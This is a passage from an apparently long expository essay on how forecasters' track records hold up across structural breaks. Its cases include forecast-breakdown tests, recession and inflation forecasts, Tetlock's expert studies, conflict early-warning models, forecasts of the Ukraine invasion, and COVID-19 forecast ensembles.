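Some relationships do hold under a new policy. During the crisis the Bank of England cut its interest rate to 0.5 percent and bought huge quantities of bonds. British output fell by 6 percent in 2008–9, but unemployment rose only from 5.5 to 8 percent. In the early 1990s, unemployment had risen from 7 to 10 percent after output fell by just 2 percent. Models that used output growth to forecast unemployment therefore predicted a large rise that did not happen. But models based on the gap between the real interest rate and growth did well, and Castle and colleagues report that this relationship had been fairly constant for 150 years. Both relationships had long records before 2008, and a forecaster could not have told from the records alone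 which one would hold.

### Testing for a forecast breakdown

Economists have formal tests of whether a forecasting method has stopped working. The best known, from *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns* (Giacomini and Rossi, 2005), compares a model's errors on the data used to fit it (in sample) with its errors on later data (out of sample). The forecaster chooses a measure of loss, such as the squared error. The "surprise loss" of each later forecast is its loss minus the average in-sample loss. If the model is as reliable as before, surprise losses should average about zero. The test divides their average by its standard error and signals a breakdown when the result is larger than chance would plausibly produce.

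Suppose a model's squared errors averaged 1.0 over the 100 months used to fit it and average 1.5 afterwards, while individual months scatter around these averages with a standard deviation of 1.5. The average surprise loss is 0.5. If the months are independent, its standard error after n months is

1.5 × √(1/n + 1/100)

At the usual 5 percent level, the test signals a breakdown when the ratio of the two exceeds 1.645. After a year the ratio is only about 1.1. It passes the threshold after 33 months, and until then the forecaster's clients are relying on forecasts with squared errors 50 percent larger than they expected. A large break shows up much sooner, but the test can't detect any break until bad forecasts have accumulated.

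More elaborate methods can't avoid this delay entirely. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) surveys the standard methods for dating breaks, which look back over a completed sample and require a minimum stretch of data on each side of a break. The first observation after a break can be mistaken for a surprise or a measurement error. Castle and colleagues note that breaks and measurement errors call for opposite corrections, so a forecaster who confuses the two makes the next forecast worse.

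A test that averages over a long period can also miss a short failure. Casini (2018), in *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure*, gives the example of a method that works well from the mid-1980s, badly from 2007 to 2012, and well again afterwards. If half the sample is used to fit the model and half to test it, the good years can offset the bad ones in the average, so the test misses the failure. Casini's alternative tests for sudden local changes in the losses, and is better at detecting brief failures and those near the end of the data.

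The test detects a rise in losses but doesn't identify the cause. Losses rise when the average shifts, but they also rise when the noise increases, even though the best single forecast may not have changed. Giacomini and Rossi therefore caution that a breakdown doesn't always mean the forecaster should change the model. Rossi (2022), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, also stresses that breaks in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting performance to change. One advantage of the test is that it ignores changes that don't affect the forecasts. In a simulation with a constant relationship between inflation and unemployment, a conventional test for breaks gave a false alarm every time because unemployment itself had drifted, but the breakdown test did not.

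The test compares each model with its own past, so it also doesn't measure how forecasters rank against each other. If noise doubles for everybody, every forecaster may show a breakdown while their ranking stays the same.

Giacomini and Rossi applied the test to forecasts of US inflation from a Phillips curve and found some evidence of a breakdown. They also found that the volatility of inflation and changes in how the US Federal Reserve set interest rates would have helped predict the surprise losses. This is consistent with the Lucas critique, although a correlation with policy doesn't prove that people's expectations were the cause. Kreye and Sibbertsen (2024), in *Testing for a Forecast Accuracy Breakdown under Long Memory*, used a related test on electricity prices. They found that the energy crisis that began in 2021 caused a breakdown in Europe, but their results for the United States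 were mixed.

### Recessions

One country has too few recessions for reliable statistics, so the main studies pool many countries. *Predicting When the Economy Will Turn* (Loungani and Trehan, 2002) describes a 2001 study by Loungani that used Consensus Forecasts, a regular survey of private economists, for 63 countries up to 1999. The study counted any year in which output fell as a recession, which gave 72 recessions. For 70 of them, the average forecast in April of the year before was for positive growth. The exceptions were Russia and Ukraine in 1996.

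An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, repeated the exercise for 1992 to 2014 and added forecasts from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Their data cover 1,306 country-years, of which 153 (12 percent) were recessions. The last column of the table shows how much the private forecasts overstated growth, on average, in those years.

| Date of forecast | Missed by private economists (of 153) | Missed by the IMF (of 153) | False alarms, private economists | Growth overstated by (points) |
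|---|---|---|---|---|
| April, year before | 148 | 147 | 8 | 5.9 |
| October, year before | 139 | 136 | 18 | 4.8 |
| April, same year | 69 | 72 | 27 | 2.0 |
| October, same year | 35 | 40 | 33 | 0.4 |

If we treat private forecasts made in April of the year before the one they covered as yes-or-no predictions of recession, they were wrong 156 times out of 1,306. Never predicting a recession would have been wrong 153 times. This comparison is a little unfair, because an economist whose central estimate is 2 percent growth may still believe there is a 20 percent chance of a recession. The size of the errors is more damning, because the April forecasts for years that turned out to be recessions were for about 3 percent growth, close to the forecasts for other years.

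An and colleagues don't claim to know why forecasters miss recessions. Forecasters may lack the information, or they may lose more by wrongly predicting a recession than they would gain by predicting one correctly. They may also be slow to accept bad news. In the data as a whole, when private forecasters cut their forecast by one point between October and April, they tend to cut it by about another third of a point by the next October, which suggests that they spread out their revisions. But this pattern largely disappears in recession years. Forecasters also miss strong booms, which an incentive to be optimistic wouldn't explain.

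Forecasters can miss a recession even when there has been no structural break. Economies are in recession about one year in eight, so a recession can be an ordinary bad outcome of an unchanged process. Loungani and Trehan's figures for industrial countries support this reading. Forecasts made in April of the year before a recovery averaged 2.1 percent growth, and actual growth averaged 2.0 percent. The equivalent forecasts for recession years were 3.5 percentage points too high. Forecasters predict recoveries well because they assume a recession will end within a year, and it usually does.

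Assuming a return to the old average also fails when a downturn lasts. In 1991, with Britain already in recession, economists forecast a normal year for 1992. They didn't recognise until the middle of 1992 that the recession would run into a second year. The assumption had worked well after most recessions, and forecasters had little way of telling at the start that this one would be different.

Recessions greatly increased forecast errors, but there is little sign that they changed the ranking of private economists and the IMF. The two groups' errors had a correlation above 0.9 over all years. Private forecasts made in October of the year before were more accurate than the IMF's for 47 of the 63 countries, significantly so for 14, while the IMF was significantly better for three. The one hint of a reversal is in forecasts made in April of the recession year. In recessions before 2008, private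 forecasts overstated growth by 2.8 points on average and the IMF's by 3.1. In recessions from 2008 on, the figures were 1.3 and 1.0. These gaps between the groups are small compared with their errors. The private figure is also an average over dozens of economists, so we can't tell from it whether individual economists changed rank within the group.

### The inflation surge of 2021–22

Inflation had been low and fairly steady in rich countries for many years before the pandemic. Koch and Noureldin (2023), in *How We Missed the Inflation Surge*, compared the IMF's inflation forecasts for 2021 and 2022 with those for 2010–2019. The earlier forecasts were almost unbiased, with actual inflation averaging 0.1 percentage points below them. In 2021, inflation was 1.7 points higher than forecast on average across the world. Outcomes for 2022 were not yet complete, so the paper measured how far the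 IMF raised its forecasts for that year between January and October, which was 3.2 points on average. The root mean squared error was 2.5 times its 2010–2019 level for 2021 and five times that level for 2022.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 explains part of the later error, but forecasts had already been wrong for a year. For 2021, Koch and Noureldin point to a stronger recovery in demand than forecasters had expected, the strain it put on supply chains, a shift in spending from services to goods, and tight labour markets. They also found that the IMF revised its forecasts too slowly, and that errors were larger for countries where revision was slower. The United States and China were the only major economies where the error was smaller in 2022 than in 2021. The IMF had raised its US forecast sharply in January 2022 in response to months of high readings. As in the example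 of the jump from 2 to 6, accuracy after the surge began depended heavily on how quickly forecasters moved away from the old average.

Probabilities failed along with central estimates. In May 2021, 36 private forecasters answered a survey about US core inflation, which excludes food and energy. *Why Did Almost Nobody See Inflation Coming?* (2022), a column in Financial Advisor, reports that their median forecast for the year was 2.3 percent and that as a group they gave a 0.5 percent chance to inflation above 4 percent. Actual core inflation was about 4.5 percent. A forecast of 0.5 percent for an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.99, almost the worst possible. One event can't prove that the probability was wrong, but if it was right, a surge like this should happen only about once in 200 years.

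A more cautious forecaster who said 10 percent every year would have scored 0.81 in 2021, and would do better over the long run if surges happen more often than about once in 19 years. But forecasters who understate small probabilities look more accurate than they are in calm periods, so the cautious forecaster would have had the worse record in the decade before the pandemic.

Central banks missed the surge too. The Bank of England seriously underestimated how much the energy crisis would raise British inflation, and at first assumed the rise would be temporary. The Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review* attributes this to too much faith in anchored expectations, meaning that businesses and households would go on expecting low inflation whatever happened to prices. That assumption is natural after a long period of stable expectations, and it is the kind the Lucas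 critique applies to.

In July 2023 the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to lead an independent review of its forecasting. The review made 12 recommendations, according to the Bank's *Forecasting for Monetary Policy making and communication* (2024). Central Banking's *What is forecasting for?* quotes the review's judgment that the Bank's main model has "significant shortcomings". It also describes a published forecast that mixes staff projections with the views of the committee that sets interest rates, so possibly nobody believes the result. This mixing makes the Bank's track record harder to interpret, because no single model or person produced the forecasts. Central banks also use forecasts to manage market expectations (Coroneo, *Forecasting for monetary policy*, 2025, discussing the review), so a published forecast may affect the inflation it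 predicts.

There is much less evidence on how forecasters rank than on how large their errors are. According to a column in the Ethiopian newspaper Addis Fortune, central banks' inflation forecasts are on average no worse than private ones and may be somewhat better. In 2021 the two differed little. None of the 18 members of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee expected core inflation above 2.5 percent, so even the most accurate member's forecast was about 2 points too low.

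In 2021 every committee member had projected too little inflation, and two years later they all projected too much. In June 2023 their projections of core inflation for the end of the year ranged from 3.6 to 4.5 percent, and the outcome was 3.2 percent. A ranking based on 2021 would have favoured a member who habitually expected more inflation than the others, but the same habit would have put that member last in 2023.

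## Forecasting wars and political upheavals

Wars begin much less often than recessions, so records of forecasting them are even harder to interpret. Most countries that are at peace this year will be at peace next year. A forecaster who always predicts no change will have an excellent record without providing any information about when wars start.

Suppose that each year 100 peaceful countries have an average risk of war of 1 percent. A forecaster who always says "no war" is right 99 percent of the time and has an expected Brier score of 0.01. A second forecaster, who says 1 percent for every country, has an expected score of 0.0099. A third can identify five countries each year where the risk is 10 percent, and the risk in each of the other 95 is about 0.5 percent. Half of all wars start in those five countries, so the third forecaster's warnings would be very useful to a diplomat or an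 aid agency. Yet this forecaster's expected score is 0.0095, barely better than the others. By the formula for telling two forecasters apart, the third forecaster's lead over the second would equal two standard errors after about 3,300 independent forecasts, or 33 years of forecasts for all 100 countries.

A structural break can be hard to see in forecasters' scores. If the yearly risk of war rises from 1 percent to 5 percent everywhere, a prediction of "no war" is still right 95 percent of the time. A forecaster who keeps saying 1 percent will have an expected Brier score of 0.0491, where lower is better, and one who knows the new rate will have 0.0475. A government that plans for the old rate will be badly unprepared, even though its forecasters score nearly as well as those who know the new one.

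The average country's base rate of war is also a poor guide once a crisis has begun. Rao (2026) points out in *Revenge of the Experts* that most published statistical models of war cover every pair of countries, including pairs with no dispute. The International Crisis Behavior project instead records cases in which leaders saw a serious threat, had limited time to respond and faced a real possibility of fighting. Of the crises since 1945, roughly a quarter involved no violence, a third minor clashes, another quarter serious clashes, and 17 percent full-scale war. Crises that began with violent acts escalated to serious clashes or war 61 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for those that began with nonviolent military moves, such as mobilisation. A record of correctly forecasting peace between countries with no dispute is therefore weak evidence of how well a forecaster would do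 in a crisis.

### Experts against simple rules

The best-known study of political forecasters is *Expert Political Judgment*, a long-running project that the psychologist Philip Tetlock published as a book in 2005. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*, 284 officials, professors, journalists and others, with views ranging from Marxist to libertarian, made 28,000 predictions about politics and economics. Most questions were about events one, three or five years ahead. People answered questions both inside and outside their own specialities, so Tetlock could compare experts with well-informed outsiders. He also compared everyone's predictions with chance and with simple extrapolation, which assumes that past frequencies or recent trends will continue.

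The experts were often only slightly more accurate than chance and usually less accurate than extrapolation. Those who appeared most in the news media tended to do worse than their less famous colleagues. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, which introduces a symposium on the findings, adds that formal statistical models outperformed everyone, as well as the extrapolation rules.

Popular accounts have sometimes exaggerated how badly experts did in Tetlock's earlier forecasting project. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) write that specialists struggled to beat people from other fields and had trouble beating base rates for changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators, but that the project never showed experts to be no better than dart-throwing chimpanzees. Tetlock thinks the wider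 evidence shows that experts can hardly beat extrapolation in stable periods or random guessing in turbulent ones. If he is right, a rule that assumes continuity gets its advantage from stable periods, and nobody has a reliable advantage in turbulent ones.

The experts differed mainly in how they thought. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's terms for people who explain events through one big idea (hedgehogs) and people who draw on many smaller ones (foxes). Foxes were better calibrated and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, reports that the best foxes' predictions explained 20 percent of the variance in outcomes and were nearly as accurate as extrapolation, while the worst hedgehogs' explained less than 7 percent.

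Foxes also changed their minds more when events surprised them, which matters more after a break than their average score does. Tetlock had asked experts in advance how likely various outcomes were if their own view was right and if a rival view was right. Bayes' rule then determines how much each expert's confidence should change. Suppose an expert is 80 percent sure of a theory that gives a coup a 10 percent chance, while the rival theory gives it 60 percent. If the coup happens, the expert's confidence should fall to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.12), or 40 percent. *Expert Political Judgment* reports that foxes moved about 59 percent as far as Bayes' rule required and hedgehogs 19 percent. In this example, the fox would end at 56 percent and the hedgehog at 72. Both would still be too confident in the old theory, but the fox would need fewer surprises to give it up.

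### The Soviet collapse

Someone who predicted every New Year from 1923 that the Soviet Union would last until the next one would have been right 68 times and wrong once, in 1991. Few experts foresaw its collapse that year. In 1988, Tetlock asked specialists about the country's future, and he interviewed them again once the outcomes were known. Across this and similar exercises, people who had been 80 percent confident were right only about half the time.

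Many forecasters kept their theories after their predictions failed, often arguing that the predicted outcome had almost happened. *Ignore confident forecasters* (Brand, 2007) summarises a talk in which Tetlock described how political advisers of the left and right explained away their failures over Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms and the Soviet collapse. Liberals had been sure that Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot, and conservatives that the Soviet Union was permanent. Tetlock called their reasoning an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", because no outcome could have changed their minds.

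An expert whose forecast failed can be right to say that it nearly came true, since unlikely things do sometimes happen. But the expert should then also count near misses against successful forecasts. Someone who correctly predicted that a regime would survive may have been lucky if the regime nearly fell.

US intelligence agencies also have a reputation for having missed the Soviet collapse. Berkowitz disputes this in *U.S. Intelligence Estimates of the Soviet Collapse*, arguing that the documents show the agencies detected the slowdown of the Soviet economy and performed much better than most people think. This is a fair defence of their analysis, but detecting a slowdown is different from giving a probability that the state will fall by a certain date. Without such probabilities, we can't score the agencies or compare them with the academics.

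A smaller part of Tetlock's project suggests that some slow changes are easier to foresee. In 1988 and 1997 he asked forecasters which of about twenty countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which borders would change. He could not score the last answers until 2022. Experts did better on nuclear weapons, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 for non-experts, and at 10 and 25 years they also beat a rule of "no change" by a wide margin. On borders, expertise gave no advantage (0.097 for experts, 0.092 for non-experts), and both groups expected too little change.

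Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed nuclear status, so the nuclear result is based on very few events. The 1988 forecasts span the end of the Cold War, which would make them a rare test of expertise across a structural break, but only four of the thirteen forecasters that year were nuclear experts. Tetlock and colleagues present the study as a reason to do better studies.

### Statistical models of conflict

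Conflict researchers use models that forecast violence month by month for individual countries or for small cells on a map. One of the most prominent is ViEWS, an early-warning system for political violence. Researchers often score such models by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case with conflict than to one without. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

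*The Currents of Conflict* (2025) lists AUCs for successive versions of ViEWS. A basic version scored 0.63. Adding information about past conflict raised the score to 0.89, and the full ensemble, which also uses social and geographic data, reached 0.95. About four fifths of the improvement therefore came from adding conflict history. The paper's own model uses only four measures of exposure to past conflict, and its AUC was within 0.02 of the full ensemble's.

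A high AUC doesn't show that a model can predict new wars. For example, a model might rank 100 places, ten of which will have conflict next month. Nine of the ten are already at war, and the tenth is a new outbreak. If the model puts the nine existing wars at the top and ranks everywhere else at random, it will place each existing war above every peaceful place, and the new outbreak above half of them on average. Its AUC is then (9 × 1 + 0.5)/10, or 0.95, which matches the ViEWS ensemble's score even though the model predicts outbreaks no better than chance. The ensemble may predict outbreaks well, but its overall AUC can't show that, so researchers have to score outbreaks separately.

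Studies that test this directly find that outbreaks of violence are much harder to predict than continuing violence. In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction*, Bazzi, Blair and colleagues assembled two decades of local data on violence in Colombia and Indonesia, the two countries with the richest local data, along with hundreds of yearly risk factors. Their models reliably identified places where violence was persistently high but predicted new outbreaks and escalations poorly.

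*The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2022) concentrates on countries that have been peaceful, where the history of violence offers little help with forecasting. Its method sorts the content of more than four million newspaper articles into topics, then uses the mix of topics to estimate each country's risk of conflict. Because outbreaks are so rare, even a good warning will usually be followed by peace, so Mueller and Rauh combine the risk estimates with a model of how a decision maker should act on them. Even a weak warning can justify cheap prevention, but only if the probability is well calibrated.

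Rare outbreaks also make single best guesses misleading. If a country has a 97 percent chance of no war deaths next month and a 3 percent chance of 1,000, a model that predicts zero will be exactly right 97 percent of the time but give no warning of the outbreak. ViEWS has run prediction competitions for outside researchers. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) describes one that required forecasts of the number of deaths together with their uncertainty, so that a model could score better by including a small chance of many deaths.

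### The invasion of Ukraine

Dated forecasts of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on February 24, 2022 are unusually well documented. By early December 2021, US intelligence was reporting Russian plans to invade with 175,000 troops, and 70,000 to 90,000 were already near the border. Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022) gives the history of forecasts on that public platform, where anyone can enter a probability.

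The table compares these forecasts with others from the same weeks. Clay Graubard, who ran a geopolitical forecasting website, gave his figures in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast (2022). Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money, while Insight Prediction used real money. Their figures for February 14 come from the blogger Scott Alexander's *Mantic Monday*, and Insight Prediction's last figure comes from his *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022). The last column gives each forecast's Brier score, given that the invasion happened.

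| Date | Forecaster | Chance of invasion | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 12 | Metaculus | 35% | 0.42 |
| About January 1 | Graubard | 62% | 0.14 |
| January 18 | Metaculus | 52% | 0.23 |
| Start of February | Graubard | 88% | 0.01 |
| February 12 | Metaculus | 65% | 0.12 |
| February 14 | Manifold | 36% | 0.41 |
| February 14 | Insight Prediction | 22% | 0.61 |
| February 19 | Metaculus | 75% | 0.06 |
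| February 20–21 | Graubard | 99% | 0.00 |
| February 22 | Metaculus | 89% | 0.01 |
| Eve of the invasion | Insight Prediction | 78% | 0.05 |

The questions differed in their wording and end dates, so small gaps between the forecasts mean little. Another crowd of 174 people also finished at 89 percent, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (2021). But that question resolved only on February 28, so its final figure may include forecasts made after the troops had crossed the border.

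Superforecasters, who had kept their lead from year to year in the Good Judgment tournaments, did not stand out in forecasting Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In *Ukraine Warcasting* (2022), written just after the invasion, Alexander judged that they had probably done worse than Metaculus, although differences in wording could explain the gap. *Predicting a global catastrophe* describes them as similarly successful but a bit slower. One of them, Robert de Neufville, told 80,000 Hours that in January he had thought an invasion made no sense and so probably wouldn't happen. He called this mirror imaging, the assumption that other people see a situation as you do. He changed his mind in February because of details of Russia's preparations, such as blood supplies and changes to the rules for conscripts.

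Giving more weight to people with good records didn't help either. Metaculus published both the plain median of its users' forecasts and a combined forecast weighted by their past accuracy. *900 forecasters on whether Russia will invade Ukraine*, written shortly before the invasion, reported 65 percent for the weighted forecast and 79 percent for the plain median. One question can't show that the weighting was wrong in general, and a more cautious forecast may do better over many crises. But Samotsvety's *Team achievements* describes a group of forecasters with top tournament results who bet correctly on the invasion, although a team's list of its own achievements is unlikely to include its misses.

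Governments disagreed more than the forecasters did. The United States issued increasingly urgent public warnings, while Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, reassured people until almost the day of the attack. Alexander noted that forecasts jumped after the United States stepped up its warnings on February 11, so some of the crowd's late accuracy may have come from believing the American government over Ukraine's. Judging which government to believe takes skill, but this works only if an intelligence agency has good information and chooses to publish it.

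### What the forecasters expected next

The same people then forecast the course of the war badly. CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine War* says that experts' judgments of the two armies were held with remarkable certainty but were "wildly at variance with reality".

Public forecasts of whether Russia would take Kyiv got worse when the war began, then improved within three weeks. Ten days before the invasion, the forecasts that Alexander collected implied that Russia, if it invaded, had about a 30 percent chance of taking the city. On the first day of the war, Metaculus users put the chance that Kyiv would fall by April as high as 90 percent. Their forecast fell to 69 percent a few days later, 14 percent by March 14 and 2 percent a week after that. Kyiv did not fall, so the 90 percent forecast had a Brier score of 0.81, while a 30 percent forecast would have scored 0.09. The questions were not identical,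 but the size of the swing suggests that forecasters overreacted to the first day's news.

Commentators' accuracy about whether Russia would invade Ukraine was a poor guide to their accuracy about how strongly Ukraine would resist. In *Ukraine Warcasting*, Alexander graded several of them on both. The strategist Edward Luttwak had argued that Ukraine would be very hard to conquer, and concluded that Putin was too sensible to try. The Russian nationalist writer Anatoly Karlin and the political commentator Richard Hanania both expected the invasion but thought resistance would be weak. The cybersecurity executive Dmitri Alperovitch did best overall, though he had said less about how the fighting would go. A ranking made on February 24, when the invasion began, would have put Luttwak near the bottom, even though he was one of the few who were right about the resistance that followed.

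Hanania had reasoned partly from the fall of Kabul six months earlier, when the Afghan government collapsed almost without a fight. The lesson he drew from that break didn't apply to the next one.

### Whether skill at updating survives

The invasion broke with decades of European history, but forecasters had warning. More than five weeks beforehand, the probability on Metaculus passed 50 percent. If most political breaks give this kind of notice, a forecaster who updates well could stay more accurate than others even when everyone's long-range forecasts fail.

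Updating well takes more than raising the forecast whenever troops move. By Rao's figures, crises that start with nonviolent military moves lead to serious fighting only 19 percent of the time. A forecaster who said 89 percent in every such crisis would have an expected Brier score of about 0.64, while one who stayed at 19 percent would score 0.15 (lower is better). To justify moving from 19 to 89 percent, a forecaster needs evidence that is about 35 times as likely before an attack as before a crisis that ends without one. Troops on a border don't meet that standard, because a good bluff needs them too. Blood supplies are better evidence, since they are more useful to an army that means to fight. To judge whether the forecasters of 2022 had this skill or were merely alarmed, we would need their forecasts for many build-ups that ended peacefully.

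Some upheavals also come with much less warning. Hanania points out that until a week before the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, Metaculus users gave only a 60 percent chance that the city would fall by 2026. Spread evenly over that period, this implies a risk of about 0.4 percent a week. An invasion by a large army requires months of visible preparation, but a government can collapse in days once its soldiers stop expecting one another to fight. The Soviet Union's economic decline was visible for years, but it was not enough to predict when the state would fall.

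Forecasters also need to know how to interpret new evidence. Graubard told 80,000 Hours that he followed a few specific questions, such as whether Ukraine would accept the terms of an earlier peace agreement and whether the United States would make security concessions. He said this model of the conflict helped him ignore irrelevant news, but that he had underestimated how far the West would support Ukraine. He also said that if the two decades in which the United States was the only superpower were unusually peaceful, a forecaster who keeps using their invasion rate as a base rate will start with too low a probability of invasion in every later crisis, and will need stronger evidence to reach the right answer.

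Records of this kind are now accumulating faster. In February 2022, the prediction markets Polymarket, Kalshi and PredictIt all avoided the question of whether Russia would invade Ukraine. In August 2026, Rao described Polymarket, Kalshi and Metaculus as often the first places where people estimate the probability that a ceasefire will hold or that one state will strike another. He also warned about manipulation, insider information and markets with few traders. Insider information is a particular problem for track records, because a trader who knew of one attack in advance may know nothing about the next.

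Even good updates to a forecast help only with decisions that can wait for them. From January 18, people following Metaculus had 37 days in which an invasion looked more likely than not, enough time to evacuate an embassy or leave Kyiv, but not to train an army or replace a country's gas supply. Those decisions depended on forecasts made years earlier, when predictions of continuity still had an excellent record.

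## Forecasting pandemics

Epidemics produce new outcomes every week, so forecasters build records much faster than they do on wars. During the COVID-19 pandemic, dozens of teams forecast the same quantities each week while lockdowns, vaccines and new variants changed how the disease spread. Researchers could therefore test directly whether the forecasters who had been most accurate remained so when conditions changed.

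### Why turning points are hard

Epidemics grow and shrink by multiplication. Suppose a region has 1,000 new cases this week, and each infected person infects an average of 1.3 others within a week. If that average, called the reproduction number, stays at 1.3, the region will have about 2,860 new cases a week four weeks from now. If it immediately drops to 0.8, the region will have about 410. A forecaster who expected the growth to continue will have predicted about seven times too many cases.

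The reproduction number falls as people become immune. It also falls when people see cases rising and stay at home, or when governments close schools, and it can rise again once people and governments relax these precautions. *A prospective evaluation of AI-augmented epidemiology to forecast COVID-19* notes that the disease influences policy and behaviour, which also influence the disease. A new variant can raise the reproduction number by spreading more easily or by infecting people who were immune to the old one.

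Cases can peak without a structural break. A forecaster who understood how immunity and caution slow an epidemic could expect a peak without assuming any change in the underlying process. A new variant is more clearly a break, because the same behaviour and vaccinations lead to a different number of infections. A forecaster who only extends recent growth will do badly in both situations.

### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

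The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the Hub in April 2020. It collected weekly forecasts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths from universities, companies, government agencies and individuals. By May 2022 it held more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Each week the Hub also combined the latest forecasts into a single ensemble forecast, which the CDC used in its public communications.

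Teams expressed their forecast for each state and week as a set of quantiles. One quantile was the number of deaths that they thought had only a 2.5 percent chance of being exceeded. The standard score for such forecasts is the weighted interval score (WIS), which averages a penalty over all the quantiles, so lower scores are better. If a team sets that number at 200 and 170 people die, the penalty for that quantile is 1.5. If 230 people die, it is 58.5, so overconfident forecasts score badly. Researchers usually divide a model's score by that of a baseline, which is a no-change forecast with a margin of uncertainty based on past weekly changes. A relative score of 0.8 means 20 percent less error than the baseline.

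Forecasts of deaths were fairly good on average. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 models on forecasts made one to four weeks ahead between April 2020 and October 2021. Eighteen beat the baseline. The ensemble did best, with a relative score of 0.61, and its 95 percent intervals contained the actual number of deaths 90 percent of the time.

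Forecasts were less accurate during waves. Models tended to predict too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In waves that Cramer and colleagues examined in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95 percent intervals contained the outcome less than 80 percent of the time. In Louisiana and Michigan they contained it at least 95 percent of the time, but they were very wide. Errors also grew the further ahead the models forecast. For the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, error scores were about three to four times as high at 20 weeks as at one week, mostly because the models underestimated the chance that deaths would rise.

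The models' rankings varied so much that each of the 28 made the best forecast for some combination of state, week and horizon. The ensemble made the best forecast less often than any other model, but it was the only one to rank in the top half more than three quarters of the time. Some individual records did last, such as that of UMass-MechBayes, which ranked among the top three models in three of the four pandemic phases that Cramer and colleagues compared. Influenza forecasting was similarly unstable. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* reports that performance varied by season and that no type of model consistently beat the others.

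Cases were much harder to forecast than deaths. People who die are usually counted as cases first, so rising cases give warning of rising deaths, but ordinary health data give no similar warning of rising cases. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts from July 2020 to December 2021. Of more than 20 teams, only seven beat the baseline on state forecasts. Only three of the models assumed that people's behaviour would change during the forecast period.

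The case forecasts were least reliable when cases were rising, which was when people most needed them. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, 95 percent intervals contained the outcome less than half the time. In the last ensemble case forecasts that the CDC published, in December 2021, actual cases fell outside the interval in most places at every horizon. Results from different states in the same wave are closely correlated, so a single wave would be limited evidence about the intervals, but they failed in three separate waves and were almost certainly too narrow.

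A model called LNQ-ens1 had the best record for forecasting cases, and its intervals were close to the right width in every phase. Its team combined three machine-learning models and adjusted their weights by hand each week. They stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, just before the Delta wave, so nobody knows whether the model's record would have survived it.

### Weighting forecasters by their records

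If past accuracy predicts future accuracy, an ensemble should improve when it gives more weight to the models with the best records. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, tested this idea alongside the Hub's weekly forecasts. Their untrained ensembles gave every model equal weight. Their trained ensembles took the ten models with the best relative scores over the previous 12 weeks and weighted them in proportion to

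exp(−θ × relative score)

where θ sets how much past accuracy counts. When θ is 0, all the models get equal weight. When θ is 5, a model with a relative score of 0.6 gets 88 percent of the weight if its only rival has a score of 1.0. Each week, Ray and colleagues chose the θ that would have given the best ensemble over the recent past.

They developed these methods on forecasts from July 2020 to April 2021, then fixed their choices and tested them on new forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. The test period included the Delta and Omicron waves. The table compares weighted ensembles with unweighted ones.

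| Forecasts | Period | Effect of weighting by past accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| US cases | Development | More accurate |
| US deaths | Development | More accurate |
| US cases | Test | Less accurate |
| US deaths | Test | More accurate |
| European cases | Test | Less accurate |
| European deaths | Test | Less accurate |

The results for US deaths are the best evidence so far that a ranking of forecasters can survive a break. A few models, including UMass-MechBayes and Karlen-pypm, were consistently good, and the weighted ensemble beat the unweighted median in nearly every week. Ray and colleagues think this was because the best models used trends in cases to anticipate changes in deaths. New variants changed how many people caught the disease, but deaths still followed cases.

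For US cases, weighting models by past accuracy gave more weight to those whose usual predictions were about to be wrong. Suppose one forecaster always predicts that cases will rise by half each week, and another always predicts no change. While cases are rising by half each week, the first is always right and gets nearly all the weight. Then weekly cases fall from 1,000 to 667. The first forecaster predicted 1,500, so the weighted ensemble is nearly 833 too high. An equal average of the two forecasts would have been 583 too high, and the second forecast alone would have been 333 too high.

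The weighted ensemble for cases twice gave a model more weight just as that model's accuracy was falling. The first was Karlen-pypm, which the ensemble relied on more after LNQ-ens1 withdrew. In July 2021 it was the only model in the Hub to predict rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had by far the best scores. It then predicted continued growth as the wave faded, and within a few weeks it had the worst scores. The second was JHUAPL-Bucky, which in January 2022 was one of the few models to capture the start of the Omicron wave but forecast far too many cases near the peak. Karlen-pypm's record was durable for deaths but not for cases, so even during one pandemic, a forecaster's record on one question was a poor guide to its record on another.

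Ray and colleagues also calculated in hindsight which weights would have been best each week. The best weights for one week were only weakly related to the best weights for the next. Perfect weighting would therefore have required frequent changes, and past scores were of little use for predicting when to make them.

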